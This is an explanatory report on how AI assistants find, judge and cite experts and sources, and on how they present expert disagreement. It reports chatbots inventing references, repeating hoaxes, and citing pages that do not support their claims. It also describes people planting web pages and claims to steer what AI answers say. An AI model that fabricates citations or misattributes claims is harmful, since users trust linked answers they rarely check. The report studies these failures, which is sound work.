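The drop in accuracy fits Kalhor and Mashhadi's finding that models store less information about researchers with fewer citations, and so have to guess more often. It doesn't mean that the people in these groups know less physics. A system that looked up candidates in a publication database before naming them could avoid most invented names. Espín-Noboa and Méndez recommend a similar system, with separate steps for finding candidates, matching them to real people and recording where the information came from. But adding ordinary web search to the restricted requests rarely helped.

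Developers could also overcorrect. Espín-Noboa gave Computer Weekly the example of Google's Gemini image generator, which depicted America's founding fathers and Nazi soldiers as people of colour before Google suspended it. She thinks users should decide what to prioritise. This works well for a conference organiser who knows what kind of speaker is missing, but less well for someone like Goldman's novice, who may not know that a field is divided or which differences between its experts matter.

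When an assistant names experts on a disputed scientific question, variety in their methods, research groups and conclusions seems more useful than matching the make-up of the profession. Looking beyond one country or generation may help the assistant find that variety, but it still has to check what each person has worked on. It could then name two or three people instead of ten, and explain what each has studied and where they stand on the question.

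## What goes wrong when assistants search the web for experts?

Searching lets an assistant check who has worked on a question and find results newer than its training data. It also makes the answer depend on what other people have put online. In some documented failures the web page was at fault, and in others the assistant misused a good page, so no single fix would prevent them all. Many published tests cover systems that have since been replaced.

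### Weak sources

Google shows an AI Overview, a short answer written by a version of its Gemini model, above many search results. In *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*, SE Ranking, which sells search marketing tools, counted 465,823 citations in AI Overviews for health searches in Germany. YouTube received 20,621 of them (4.43%), more than any other site. eWeek's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries* reports that academic journals and government health institutions together received about 1%.

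Google replied in January 2026 that AI Overviews look for high-quality content in any format, and that health authorities and licensed doctors also publish on YouTube. This is a fair objection, because the real source of a video is whoever made it. The count doesn't distinguish a hospital's channel from a supplement seller's, and SE Ranking's figures don't show how many of the answers were wrong. The low share for journals and government bodies is harder to justify, although journal articles are often unsuitable for patients. Only 36% of the cited pages appeared in Google's ordinary top ten for the same search, so most users would never have found the rest. AI Overviews appeared on more than 82% of the health searches in the study, according to Search Engine Journal.

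A peer-reviewed audit of searches about pregnancy and baby care had less worrying results. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared AI Overviews with featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a web page directly. Both drew mostly on health and wellness websites, but the snippets also often linked to commercial sources. On this measure, the AI answers may be better than what Google showed before.

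Some of the cited pages may have been written by other models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes an audit of four AI search engines with 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. All four engines cited pages that detection software flagged as AI-generated. An assistant that cites such a page may be relying on another model's summary of studies it should have read itself. However, detection software makes mistakes, and an AI-generated page can be accurate.

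### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers to warn readers not to rely on them, often years after publication. A model's training data may include a paper but not the warning. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three downloadable models, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models said the paper had not been retracted. When they did recognise a retraction, they often gave the wrong reasons for it. A similar test on 34,070 sound papers produced only 28 false claims of retraction.

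Assistants that search the web can still miss retractions, even though retraction notices are public. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked each tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, state whether a journal had retracted it, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools made for researchers (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) never got all five right. In answers about the general topic, Microsoft Copilot included 2 of the retracted papers without a warning, the fewest of any tool, and SciSpace included 8, the most.

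The researchers marked strictly, counting an answer as wrong if it called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction. Ten of the papers were the most cited retracted papers they could find, so these were more likely than most to turn up in a search. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools may have done badly because they rely on databases that miss recent retractions. The test did not include any system released in 2026.

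An assistant can also avoid retracted papers because it invents references instead. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, wrote questions that pointed to 93 retracted papers on stem cells, such as "Which study concludes that…?" The right response was to name the paper and mention the retraction. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and recognised the retraction in 46. Grok 3 based 69 answers on them and recognised the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-v3 based only one answer on a retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

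This matters for anyone who wants to score assistants on retractions. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes the following measure:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

If each answer in the stem cell test had contained one supporting citation, ChatGPT-4o would have scored 1 − 28/93, or 0.70. DeepSeek-v3 would have scored 1 − 1/93, or 0.99, mostly by citing papers that don't exist. The score therefore needs a separate check that the references are real. It also weights all citations equally, so an answer with one retracted paper among its 20 citations scores 0.95 even if that paper is the only evidence for the main claim.

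### Invented experts and findings

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by screens. Her team described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers released without peer review). By April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

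Anyone who read the preprints could easily have spotted the hoax. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". Even so, researchers cited the work in a peer-reviewed journal. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says the citation made chatbots treat the condition as more credible, though she gives no measurements. She also says the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other explanations before the made-up condition.

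The systems tested were from 2024. Repeating the test now would show little, because the hoax is famous and searching for the word brings up articles that explain it.

Assistants that search newspapers can find quotes from experts who don't exist, a growing problem in the press. *Named* (Waugh, 2026), published by the journalism trade publication Press Gazette, lists more than 50 apparently fake experts who had appeared over 1,000 times in the British press. A follow-up, *Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026), examined 250 articles that quoted experts in five British newspapers. In 24 of them, the expert did not exist, could not be traced or had no name. Waugh and Ponsford had picked newspapers with a history of publishing fakes, so the rate for the press as a whole is probably lower. One travel company admitted that its much-quoted writer was not a real person. The Sun deleted five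 of the articles, and the Mirror's publisher said that it had tightened its rules.

Companies mostly invent these experts to get newspapers to link to their sites, which raises the sites in search results. Neither investigation tested whether assistants repeat what the fake experts say. But an assistant might assume that a name appearing in several national newspapers belongs to an expert.

In a more direct case from mid-2026, an AI answer presented a fake as real. Reporters at ProPublica found a website for an oil storage company that claimed more than 850 employees and listed senior executives with long careers. The company is legally registered, but the reporters could find no trace of the executives they looked up, and its Texas phone numbers also appeared online for a taxi service and a baklava caterer. Google's AI Overview described the company as a real business and named it as a recent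 winner of an industry award. Google replied that there may be no high-quality information for uncommon searches like these, and that it uses such examples to improve. That explanation is probably right, but the answer would have been much less misleading with a note that the only source found was the company's own website.

### One claim on many sites

Someone who wants a false claim to look well supported can publish it on many websites. The Pravda network republishes pro-Kremlin claims on about 150 websites. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false stories in about a third of their answers.

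A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found a much smaller problem. About 5% of the chatbots' answers repeated Russian disinformation, and 8% referred to sites linked to the Kremlin, often with a warning. The researchers argued that this happened mainly where reliable sources had published little on the subject. The two results are compatible, because NewsGuard asked about stories it already knew the network was spreading, so its figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter the problem. Both studies tested systems from 2025 or earlier.

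Copies can also spread without any campaign. In *The AI Slop Loop*, search marketing consultant lilyraynyc describes publishing an invented story about Google as an experiment. An AI search answer repeated the story and added context. ChatGPT repeated it too, but noted that it didn't match Google's official communications. The consultant deleted the article after hearing that other websites had automatically copied it. By then, an assistant that counted pages would have found several sources for a claim that one person had invented. The models in the laboratory experiments did give repeated text too much weight.

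Assistants can still give wrong answers about false claims after fact-checkers have debunked them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims before and after it published articles debunking them. Some answers improved, but others were still wrong. In one case, a Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging London's mayor over the city's priorities. It then added a false claim that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

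### An official page that changes

In November 2025, the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, creating a natural test of how far assistants rely on official websites. No systematic study seems to have compared what they told users before and after the change. A good one would ask each assistant the same question with search on and off. An assistant that answers from training would probably repeat the old page, while one that searches may find the new wording, the paediatricians' objections to it, or both.

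This failure is the reverse of the problem with retractions. When a journal retracts a paper, the newer notice is right and the older text is unreliable, but on the CDC's site the older text matched the research and the newer text did not. A rule that always prefers the latest version would work for retractions and fail for the CDC's page, so an assistant has to find out why a page changed. A retraction notice usually gives a reason that other people can check, such as faked data, whereas the CDC reported no new finding.

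### Good sources that don't support the sentence

An assistant can find an excellent source and then attribute a claim to it that the source doesn't contain. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required several sources. For each sentence with a citation, software checked whether the link worked, and another model judged whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows the results for six of the models, in percent.

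| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A user who clicks a citation will therefore almost always reach a real page about the right subject, which makes the unsupported claims hard to notice. Newer models didn't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 (58.7%) scored above Sonnet 4.5 (51.8%).

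More searching seemed to make citations less reliable. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of searches and other tool calls that two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

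The measurement may explain part of the problem. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any the model had written as its own summary. Longer reports probably contain more of these sentences. Onweller and colleagues also call their measure "factual accuracy", but a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it.

*Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test that the AI company Oumi ran at the request of the New York Times. Oumi put factual questions to Google and checked separately whether each AI Overview was correct and whether the cited text supported it. With Gemini 3, in early 2026, about 91% of 1,609 answers were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across versions, accuracy rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to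 94% with Gemini 3, while the share of answers that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%.

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Google said the study had "serious holes" because the test questions contain errors and don't resemble real searches. A more serious limitation is that Oumi compared each answer only with the passage that Google's link highlighted, so a claim counted as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the page. Oumi also sells tools for detecting such errors. But some of the mistakes are plain. When asked about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, Google found the right website, which listed him as a member of a classical music hall of fame, and then claimed there was no record of his induction.

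An older audit helps to show what such percentages mean. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public systems and scored the answers on eight measures. Two of them are easy to confuse:

- Unsupported statements: the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports.
- Citation accuracy: the share of citations that point to a source which supports the statement.

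An answer that lists the right sources but attaches them to the wrong sentences can have few unsupported statements and still have low citation accuracy. In August 2025, GPT-5's deep research mode, which searches many times before it writes a long report, left 12.5% of its statements unsupported. Perplexity's deep research mode left 97.5% unsupported. This seems inconsistent with Perplexity's citation accuracy of 58%, since every accurate citation belongs to a supported statement. The most likely explanation is that most of the accurate citations were on statements that the audit had classed as irrelevant. A model judged whether statements were supported, and it agreed only moderately with human checkers.

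Other tests give higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research tool to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. These tests used different questions and different definitions, so none gives a general error rate for assistants. They all show that a working link is weak evidence for the sentence it follows.

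### Pages written for assistants to cite

Companies have long tried to raise their pages in search results, and some now want assistants to cite them. Researchers disagree about how much rewriting a page helps. According to Jinadu and colleagues, a 2024 study found that it could make a page up to 40% more visible in AI answers, but a later test, C-SEO Bench, found such methods largely ineffective compared with ordinary search optimisation. Any gains also shrank as more competitors used the same methods, because one page can only become more prominent at another's expense.

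Part of the disagreement may come from differences in setting. "Up to 40%" describes the best case, and the first company to try a technique can lose its advantage when everyone copies it. The hoaxes suggest that competition matters a great deal. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, wrote an article naming himself the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs, and both Google's AI and ChatGPT repeated the claim. Nobody else had written on the subject. Someone who wanted to change what assistants say about aspartame would have to compete with thousands of pages, including those of the WHO and EFSA. A new chemical or a little-known researcher would be a much easier target.

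ForkLog reported in May 2026 that Google had extended its spam policy to cover attempts to influence AI answers. Offending sites may fall in the rankings or disappear from search. The policy should discourage companies that depend on search traffic, but probably not someone who can abandon one website and start another.

People who want an assistant to recommend them have a similar incentive. In July 2026, Żatuchin asked four current models with web search, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to recommend estate agents, car sales staff and insurance brokers in Europe (*Who Gets Named*, 2026). They named a person in 25.8% of their answers. Those answers cited people's own websites 2.6 percentage points more often than the other answers did, and industry directories 4.3 points more often. The differences are small, and they don't show that a personal website causes a recommendation. Żatuchin also works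 for a company in this business, and the study didn't cover scientists, who, unlike most estate agents, have publication records that an assistant can check.

### Which of the four views would have helped?

The table gives a rough judgement for each failure. It assumes that the assistant follows one view and ignores the others.

| Failure | Most likely to help | Most likely to make it worse |
|---|---|---|
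| Weak sources | Standing, judged by institution | Standing, judged by links |
| Retracted papers | Consensus | Standing, judged by citations |
| Invented experts and findings | Track record, or weighing the evidence | Standing, judged by mentions |
| One claim on many sites | Track record, checked independently | Consensus, counted by pages |
| A changed official page | Consensus, or weighing the evidence | Standing, judged by institution |
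| Good source, unsupported sentence | None | Possibly weighing the evidence |

Ranking by standing looks bad in this table partly because famous failures tend to involve sources that looked respectable. Weak sources are probably a far more common problem than invented diseases, and an assistant can easily avoid many of them by preferring a hospital's page to an anonymous blog. The trouble comes from measuring standing by popularity, since YouTube attracts a huge number of links and a retracted paper keeps its earlier citations.

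Weighing the evidence would have exposed bixonimania at once if the assistant had opened the preprint. It helps less with retracted papers, because a paper with faked data can look sound to anyone who reads only the text. Recent reviews by specialists are a better guide to these, because specialists are more likely to have heard about the retraction and left the paper out.

A consensus of specialists is also a good defence against the Pravda network, but only if the assistant looks for specialists. An assistant that counts ten matching web pages as a consensus would be easier to fool than one that found a single page. Scoring track records by agreement between sources, as RA-RAG does, has the same weakness, so someone has to check some of the network's claims independently. An invented expert is easier to catch by checking past claims, since there are none to find, although a real newcomer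 has none either.

None of the four views deals with unsupported sentences, because they are all about choosing a source and this failure happens afterwards. An assistant might rightly rely on JECFA for a question about diet cola, link to the correct report, and still give a daily limit that JECFA never set. Weighing the evidence could even increase the risk if it leads an assistant to read dozens of pages and confuse them, as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 seem to have done.

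## Should an answer give a verdict or the range of expert opinion?

An assistant that has found good sources and read them correctly still has to decide what to tell the user. It could say that two cans of diet cola a day are unlikely to cause cancer, and how sure the specialists are. Or it could explain what IARC, JECFA and their critics think and let the user judge. Experiments on readers suggest that both kinds of answer can mislead, depending on the wording.

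### The case for a verdict

Most people who ask a factual question want an answer. Goldman's novice can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, so a list of positions leaves the novice unsure which to believe. If the assistant doesn't state its conclusion, the user may pick the position that sounds most familiar or most alarming.

Listing the range of expert opinion also requires judgment, because someone has to decide who is qualified to be on the list and how much space each view gets. In an answer about vaccines and autism, leaving out the supposed link amounts to rejecting it, and giving it equal space suggests that it is a serious possibility. Always presenting two sides also rewards people for supplying an opposing view, which is much easier than supplying good evidence.

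A verdict can be that a question is still open. "Physicists have not settled what causes superconductivity in the cuprates" is an accurate verdict. People who favor giving verdicts object when specialists lean heavily one way and an assistant withholds this from the user.

### The case for the range

The main argument for laying out the range of expert opinion is that a few assistants now advise so many people. Suppose a million people ask the same question. If they consult a thousand separate advisers who are each right 80% of the time, about 200,000 people will get a wrong answer, but they will soon meet others who heard something different. If they all consult one assistant that is right 90% of the time, there is a 10% chance that all million will get a wrong answer. The assistant is the better adviser for each person, but its mistakes are harder to discover because nobody hears a different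 answer.

This is a good argument for telling users about disagreement, but a weaker one for withholding the verdict. An assistant in 1950 could have told users that most geologists rejected continental drift but some in South Africa took it seriously, and why.

Another argument is that many disputes are partly about values, on which specialists have no special authority. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a test for answers on controversial topics called "maximum equal approval". The same percentage of people on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Suppose an assistant drafts three answers about raising the minimum wage. The first wins approval from 90% of supporters and 30% of opponents, the second from 65% of each side, and the third from 50% of each side. Under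 this test, the second answer is the best.

The test is harder to apply when the public is divided on a question that specialists agree about. If people who believe that vaccines cause autism approve only of answers that treat the question as open, the assistant would have to exaggerate the doubt to win equal approval. Stray asks only that an answer include people's perspective fairly, not that they agree with the answer, so some of them might accept an accurate account of their view followed by the evidence against it. But the proposal is about political neutrality, and it seems better suited to questions about what to do than about what causes a disease.

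### What OpenAI and the US government ask for

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document has been reorganised around five values. Two of these values bear on this question. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

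In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The passage is about models that decide what a person really wants or what society should choose. It therefore supports leaving the decision about diet cola to the person who drinks it, but gives little reason to avoid saying whether aspartame causes cancer.

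OpenAI's earlier rules can also support either side. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* asked models to default to objectivity and not to steer users with an agenda. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a set of "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in the new version. Someone who favours giving the range could cite the principle that OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models to undermine human autonomy. Someone who favours a verdict could cite the principle that people who use ChatGPT should have easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information". Many of the other rules are defaults that users can override, so they can ask for only a verdict or for every position in detail.

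In July 2025, an executive order told US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the order, these models should prioritise scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. These are reasonable standards for answers about science, but it is hard to decide which information is reliable. An official could argue that the CDC's rewritten page makes the information on vaccines and autism contradictory, and that a neutral model should therefore call the question open.

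### What two opposing experts do to a reader

False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when specialists are not evenly divided. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, tested its effects with news articles about vaccines and autism. They randomly assigned 327 people to read claims for and against a link, only the claims against, only the claims for, or something unrelated. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to believe that experts were divided. The analysis suggested that the balanced article lowered their certainty by making them think experts disagreed.

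A journalist who quotes both sides usually implies that there is a real dispute, so these readers, if they knew nothing else, had some reason to believe there was one. An obvious remedy is to quote both sides and say how many experts are on each. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, notes that the BBC's governing body and the American broadcaster NPR both recommended something similar. He then tested whether it works when readers have the exact numbers.

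Koehler used a real panel of economists from leading US universities. Each of 393 participants saw one statement and the percentages of the panel that agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. Some participants also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. The last column of the table, calculated from the other three, gives the chance that two economists picked at random from the panel would hold the same opinion.

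| Statement, in brief | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Two at random share an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

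On the first two issues, participants who had read the comments saw much less agreement among the economists than those who had seen only the numbers. On the other two, the comments made little difference. Readers of the comments also distinguished less between the two kinds of issue when judging whether the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. Showing the numbers before or after the comments made no significant difference to perceived agreement.

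Some of this was plainly a mistake. In one question, Koehler asked for the probability in the last column. Two comments can't change that number, yet people who had read the comments distinguished less clearly between the high and low figures. When he asked how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement, the comments had no statistically significant effect. So people may have remembered the numbers fairly well and still come away with an impression of conflict.

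The comments also show that readers may learn little from being told that an expert disagrees. The economist who disagreed about taxi prices objected that efficiency is not the same as welfare, then added, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." A reader told only that this economist disagreed would probably guess wrong about their view of the policy.

Koehler found smaller effects in three experiments on film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked a film and estimated its overall score out of 100. Some also read extracts from the most positive and most negative reviews. In the third experiment, these readers had to rate each extract, which made them pay attention to it. They estimated an average score of 84 for well-reviewed films, compared with 89 among participants who saw only the counts. Their estimates for mediocre films hardly changed.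 The findings on films and economics may not apply to toxicology, and Koehler notes that earlier experiments with science news had mixed results. In one, a pair of conflicting articles made people less certain about one scientific issue and more certain about another.

Some evidence suggests that stating the consensus helps. Northwestern University (2022) describes research finding that two-sided coverage can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change, but that people gave less weight to those who deny climate change after reading a statement that emphasised the consensus. This fits with Koehler's results if such statements reduce the effect of false balance without removing it. An assistant should therefore say how far specialists agree, but it shouldn't expect this to fully offset the effect of quoting two opposing sides.

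### What happens when readers hear that specialists agree

The largest test of consensus messages is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), with 10,527 participants. Before reading any message, 72% of them underestimated how many climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The average estimate was about 85%, while the study took 97% as the correct figure. Some participants then read a message that stated the 97% figure.

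The message changed what people thought scientists believed much more than it changed their own beliefs. Perceived agreement among scientists rose by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), which puts the average person who read the message above roughly 68% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if it had no effect. Belief in climate change and its human causes rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which puts the average reader above roughly 52% to 54% of those who didn't read it. Worry rose by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the researchers found no direct effect on support for public action.

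Part of the difference arises because people who have just read "97%" can repeat it without changing their minds. Many participants also probably believed in climate change already, which left little room for an increase. They were a convenience sample, and 68% had a university degree, so the effect sizes may differ in the general population. The message changed perceptions more among people who had less trust in climate scientists and among those on the political right, so it doesn't seem to reach only people who already agree.

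These results bear on the worry that verdicts will narrow what people believe. One sentence about the consensus corrected people's mistaken beliefs about what experts think but barely changed their own opinions. But the participants read it only once, and nobody knows what happens when someone hears the same verdict from the same assistant for years. The effect on belief may also be larger when people have no firm opinion on a subject. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach reported that a consensus message increased support for childhood vaccines in a randomised experiment.

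Some participants in the 27 countries also read a more forceful message, that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change is a crisis, but adding it made no difference to their own beliefs, worry or support for action.

### Citations that nobody opens

Assistants often support a verdict with links, and people trust answers with links more, whether or not the links are any good. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own in March 2024. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants got citations from a Google search for the answer, while others got citations taken at random from other people's questions.

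People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though they trusted random citations less than relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. GPT-4 didn't use even the relevant citations to write its answers, because the software searched for them after GPT-4 had finished writing.

People checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (10%), and checking meant only hovering over a number to see the web address. People who checked an answer tended to trust it less, but they may have checked because they already doubted it. When people checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations. The extra trust from citations seems to have disappeared once people could see where the links led, although too few answers were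 checked to be sure.

The errors in real assistants' citations are harder to notice than these. A user could spot a random link by glancing at the address, but not a link to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim, which was the common fault in the audit by Onweller and colleagues. An assistant can make checking easier by naming the body and its finding in the sentence itself, so the user knows what to look for on the page.

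### Three answers about aspartame

Suppose a user writes: "I drink two cans of diet cola a day. Does aspartame cause cancer?" One possible answer overstates the authority behind it:

> No. The World Health Organization has confirmed that aspartame is safe, and leading regulators around the world agree. The science is settled, so you can keep drinking diet cola without worrying.

The practical advice is reasonable, but the support for it is misleading. It leaves out the classification by IARC, the WHO's cancer agency, and "safe" has no meaning without an amount. "Regulators around the world agree" suggests many separate investigations, when the regulators relied largely on the same studies. If the user later sees a headline about IARC's classification, they may conclude that the assistant hid something and stop believing the part that was right.

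Another answer gives false balance:

> Experts are divided. The WHO's cancer agency says aspartame may cause cancer, and one research group found tumours in animals that ate it. The soft drinks industry and the US Food and Drug Administration say it is safe. There are studies on both sides, so you will have to decide for yourself.

Each of these statements is defensible on its own. Stray points out that someone can deceive people using only true facts, and this answer comes close. It presents IARC and the FDA as giving opposite answers to the same question, although IARC was not judging the risk from two cans a day. By putting the FDA next to the soft drinks industry, it makes a regulator's judgement look like a commercial one. "Studies on both sides" conceals that the positive animal results all came from one group. The last sentence also leaves the scientific question to the user, who asked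 because they couldn't settle it themselves.

A better answer names each body, says what it judged and explains the disagreement:

> Drinking two cans a day of a drink sweetened with aspartame probably won't cause cancer, though studies can't rule out a very small risk. JECFA, the United Nations panel that assesses food additives, found no convincing evidence that aspartame causes cancer. A 70-kilogram adult would need more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed its limit, depending on the drink and assuming no aspartame from other food. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, calls aspartame "possibly carcinogenic", but it judges whether something can cause cancer at all, not how likely that is at the amounts people drink. Three studies linked artificially sweetened drinks to liver cancer, but other differences between people who do and don't drink them could explain this. The two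 panels read much the same research in 2023 and differed most over animal studies, in which only one research group found extra cancers. US and European food regulators broadly agree with JECFA. Campaigners who want stricter rules object that JECFA relies heavily on one industry-funded study from 1981. Whether to avoid such an uncertain risk is up to you.

The answer gives its verdict first, for the amount the user mentioned. "Probably not" is more accurate than "no", but the caveat follows the verdict, so it only limits how sure the user should be. The CDC's page on vaccines and autism uses a similar caveat to cast doubt on the conclusion itself.

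The answer describes each body by its field instead of its prestige. It calls JECFA "the panel that assesses food additives" so that the user can see why its opinion is relevant to diet cola, which "a leading international authority" would not explain. Similarly, describing a person as "a toxicologist who has run feeding studies on sweeteners" is more useful than "a Harvard professor". If someone's expertise lies in another field, the answer should say so.

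The answer gives no percentage of specialists who agree, because neither panel's report is a survey of toxicologists. It gives the panels' conclusions and where they differed, and notes that they read much the same research so that the user won't count them as two independent investigations. It also explains why the panels disagreed instead of quoting one scientist from each side. Koehler's results suggest that such a pair of quotations could make experts seem deeply divided even with accurate numbers beside it.

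Conflicts of interest are harder to word fairly. The campaigners' objection is about who paid for one study, not about JECFA's members, so "the industry-backed JECFA" would be wrong. The answer links the funding to that study and says who raised the objection. It calls them campaigners because they have an aim of their own. If the assistant quoted a sweetener trade association's defense of aspartame from a news story, it should name the association instead of writing "experts say".

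The limits appear next to the findings they apply to. The user learns what IARC judges and what it doesn't in the same sentence, and learns why the liver cancer studies are inconclusive right after hearing about them. A general warning at the end, such as "more research is needed", would give the user no information specific to this subject, because it applies to almost any subject.

The answer leaves out the minority of IARC's experts who wanted a stronger category, and someone who favours giving the range could fairly object. In a short reply to a cola drinker, though, mentioning them could make the disagreement seem larger than it is, because the experts disagreed about the hazard, not the risk at that amount. A toxicologist who asked the same question should hear about the minority, the grading of each animal study and the arguments over the one research group's methods.

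## Can better source judgement be trained and tested?

A careful person can spend an hour on one answer about aspartame, but an assistant has to choose and describe sources for millions of questions. Researchers have therefore tried to build better judgement into models and the search systems around them. Most of their methods need a credibility score for each document and a model that uses it well. Training models to use these scores has been much easier than producing useful scores.

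### Training on labelled documents

The simplest approach is to write "high", "medium" or "low" credibility beside each document in the model's input. The models of early 2024 made poor use of such labels without practice. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, gave them that practice in four steps:

1. They collected about 15,000 examples from existing sets of questions, reading exercises and dialogues, with documents for each.
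2. A search program scored how closely each document or sentence matched the question, and the researchers turned the scores into the three labels.
3. GPT-3.5 received the question, the labelled documents and the right answer, and wrote an explanation that used the labels to reach that answer.
4. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on these explanations, which means that they continued the models' training until the models wrote similar ones.

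One test used 480 news quiz questions. Each question came with real news and with fake articles that language models had written to support a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when three quarters of the articles were fake.

| Model | No labels | Labels only | Labels and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9 | 21.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4 | 22.7 | 48.3 |
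| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 31.5 | 61.3 |

These gains are large, but the models had learned to use credibility labels rather than to judge sources themselves. In the training examples, "high credibility" only meant that the text closely matched the question, so a quack's page could have received that label if it addressed the question directly. In the news test, the researchers knew which articles were fake and marked their sources as unreliable. Even with that help, the best model got 39% of the questions wrong. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method for assessing credibility needs more work.

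### Turning down a document's influence

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, changed the model's calculations without retraining it. As a model reads, it works out how much each earlier piece of text should influence what comes next. Units called attention heads do this in parallel, and each head's weights add up to 1. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 of these heads. CrAM reduces the weight that some of them give to doubtful documents:

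1. Give every document a credibility score, s.
2. Rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, using (s − lowest)/(highest − lowest).
3. Find the heads that matter. For 100 practice questions, block one head's attention to a false document and measure how far the probability of the wrong answer falls. Repeat this for every head and keep those with the largest effect.
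4. When a user asks a question, multiply the chosen heads' attention to each document by its rescaled score, then adjust the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

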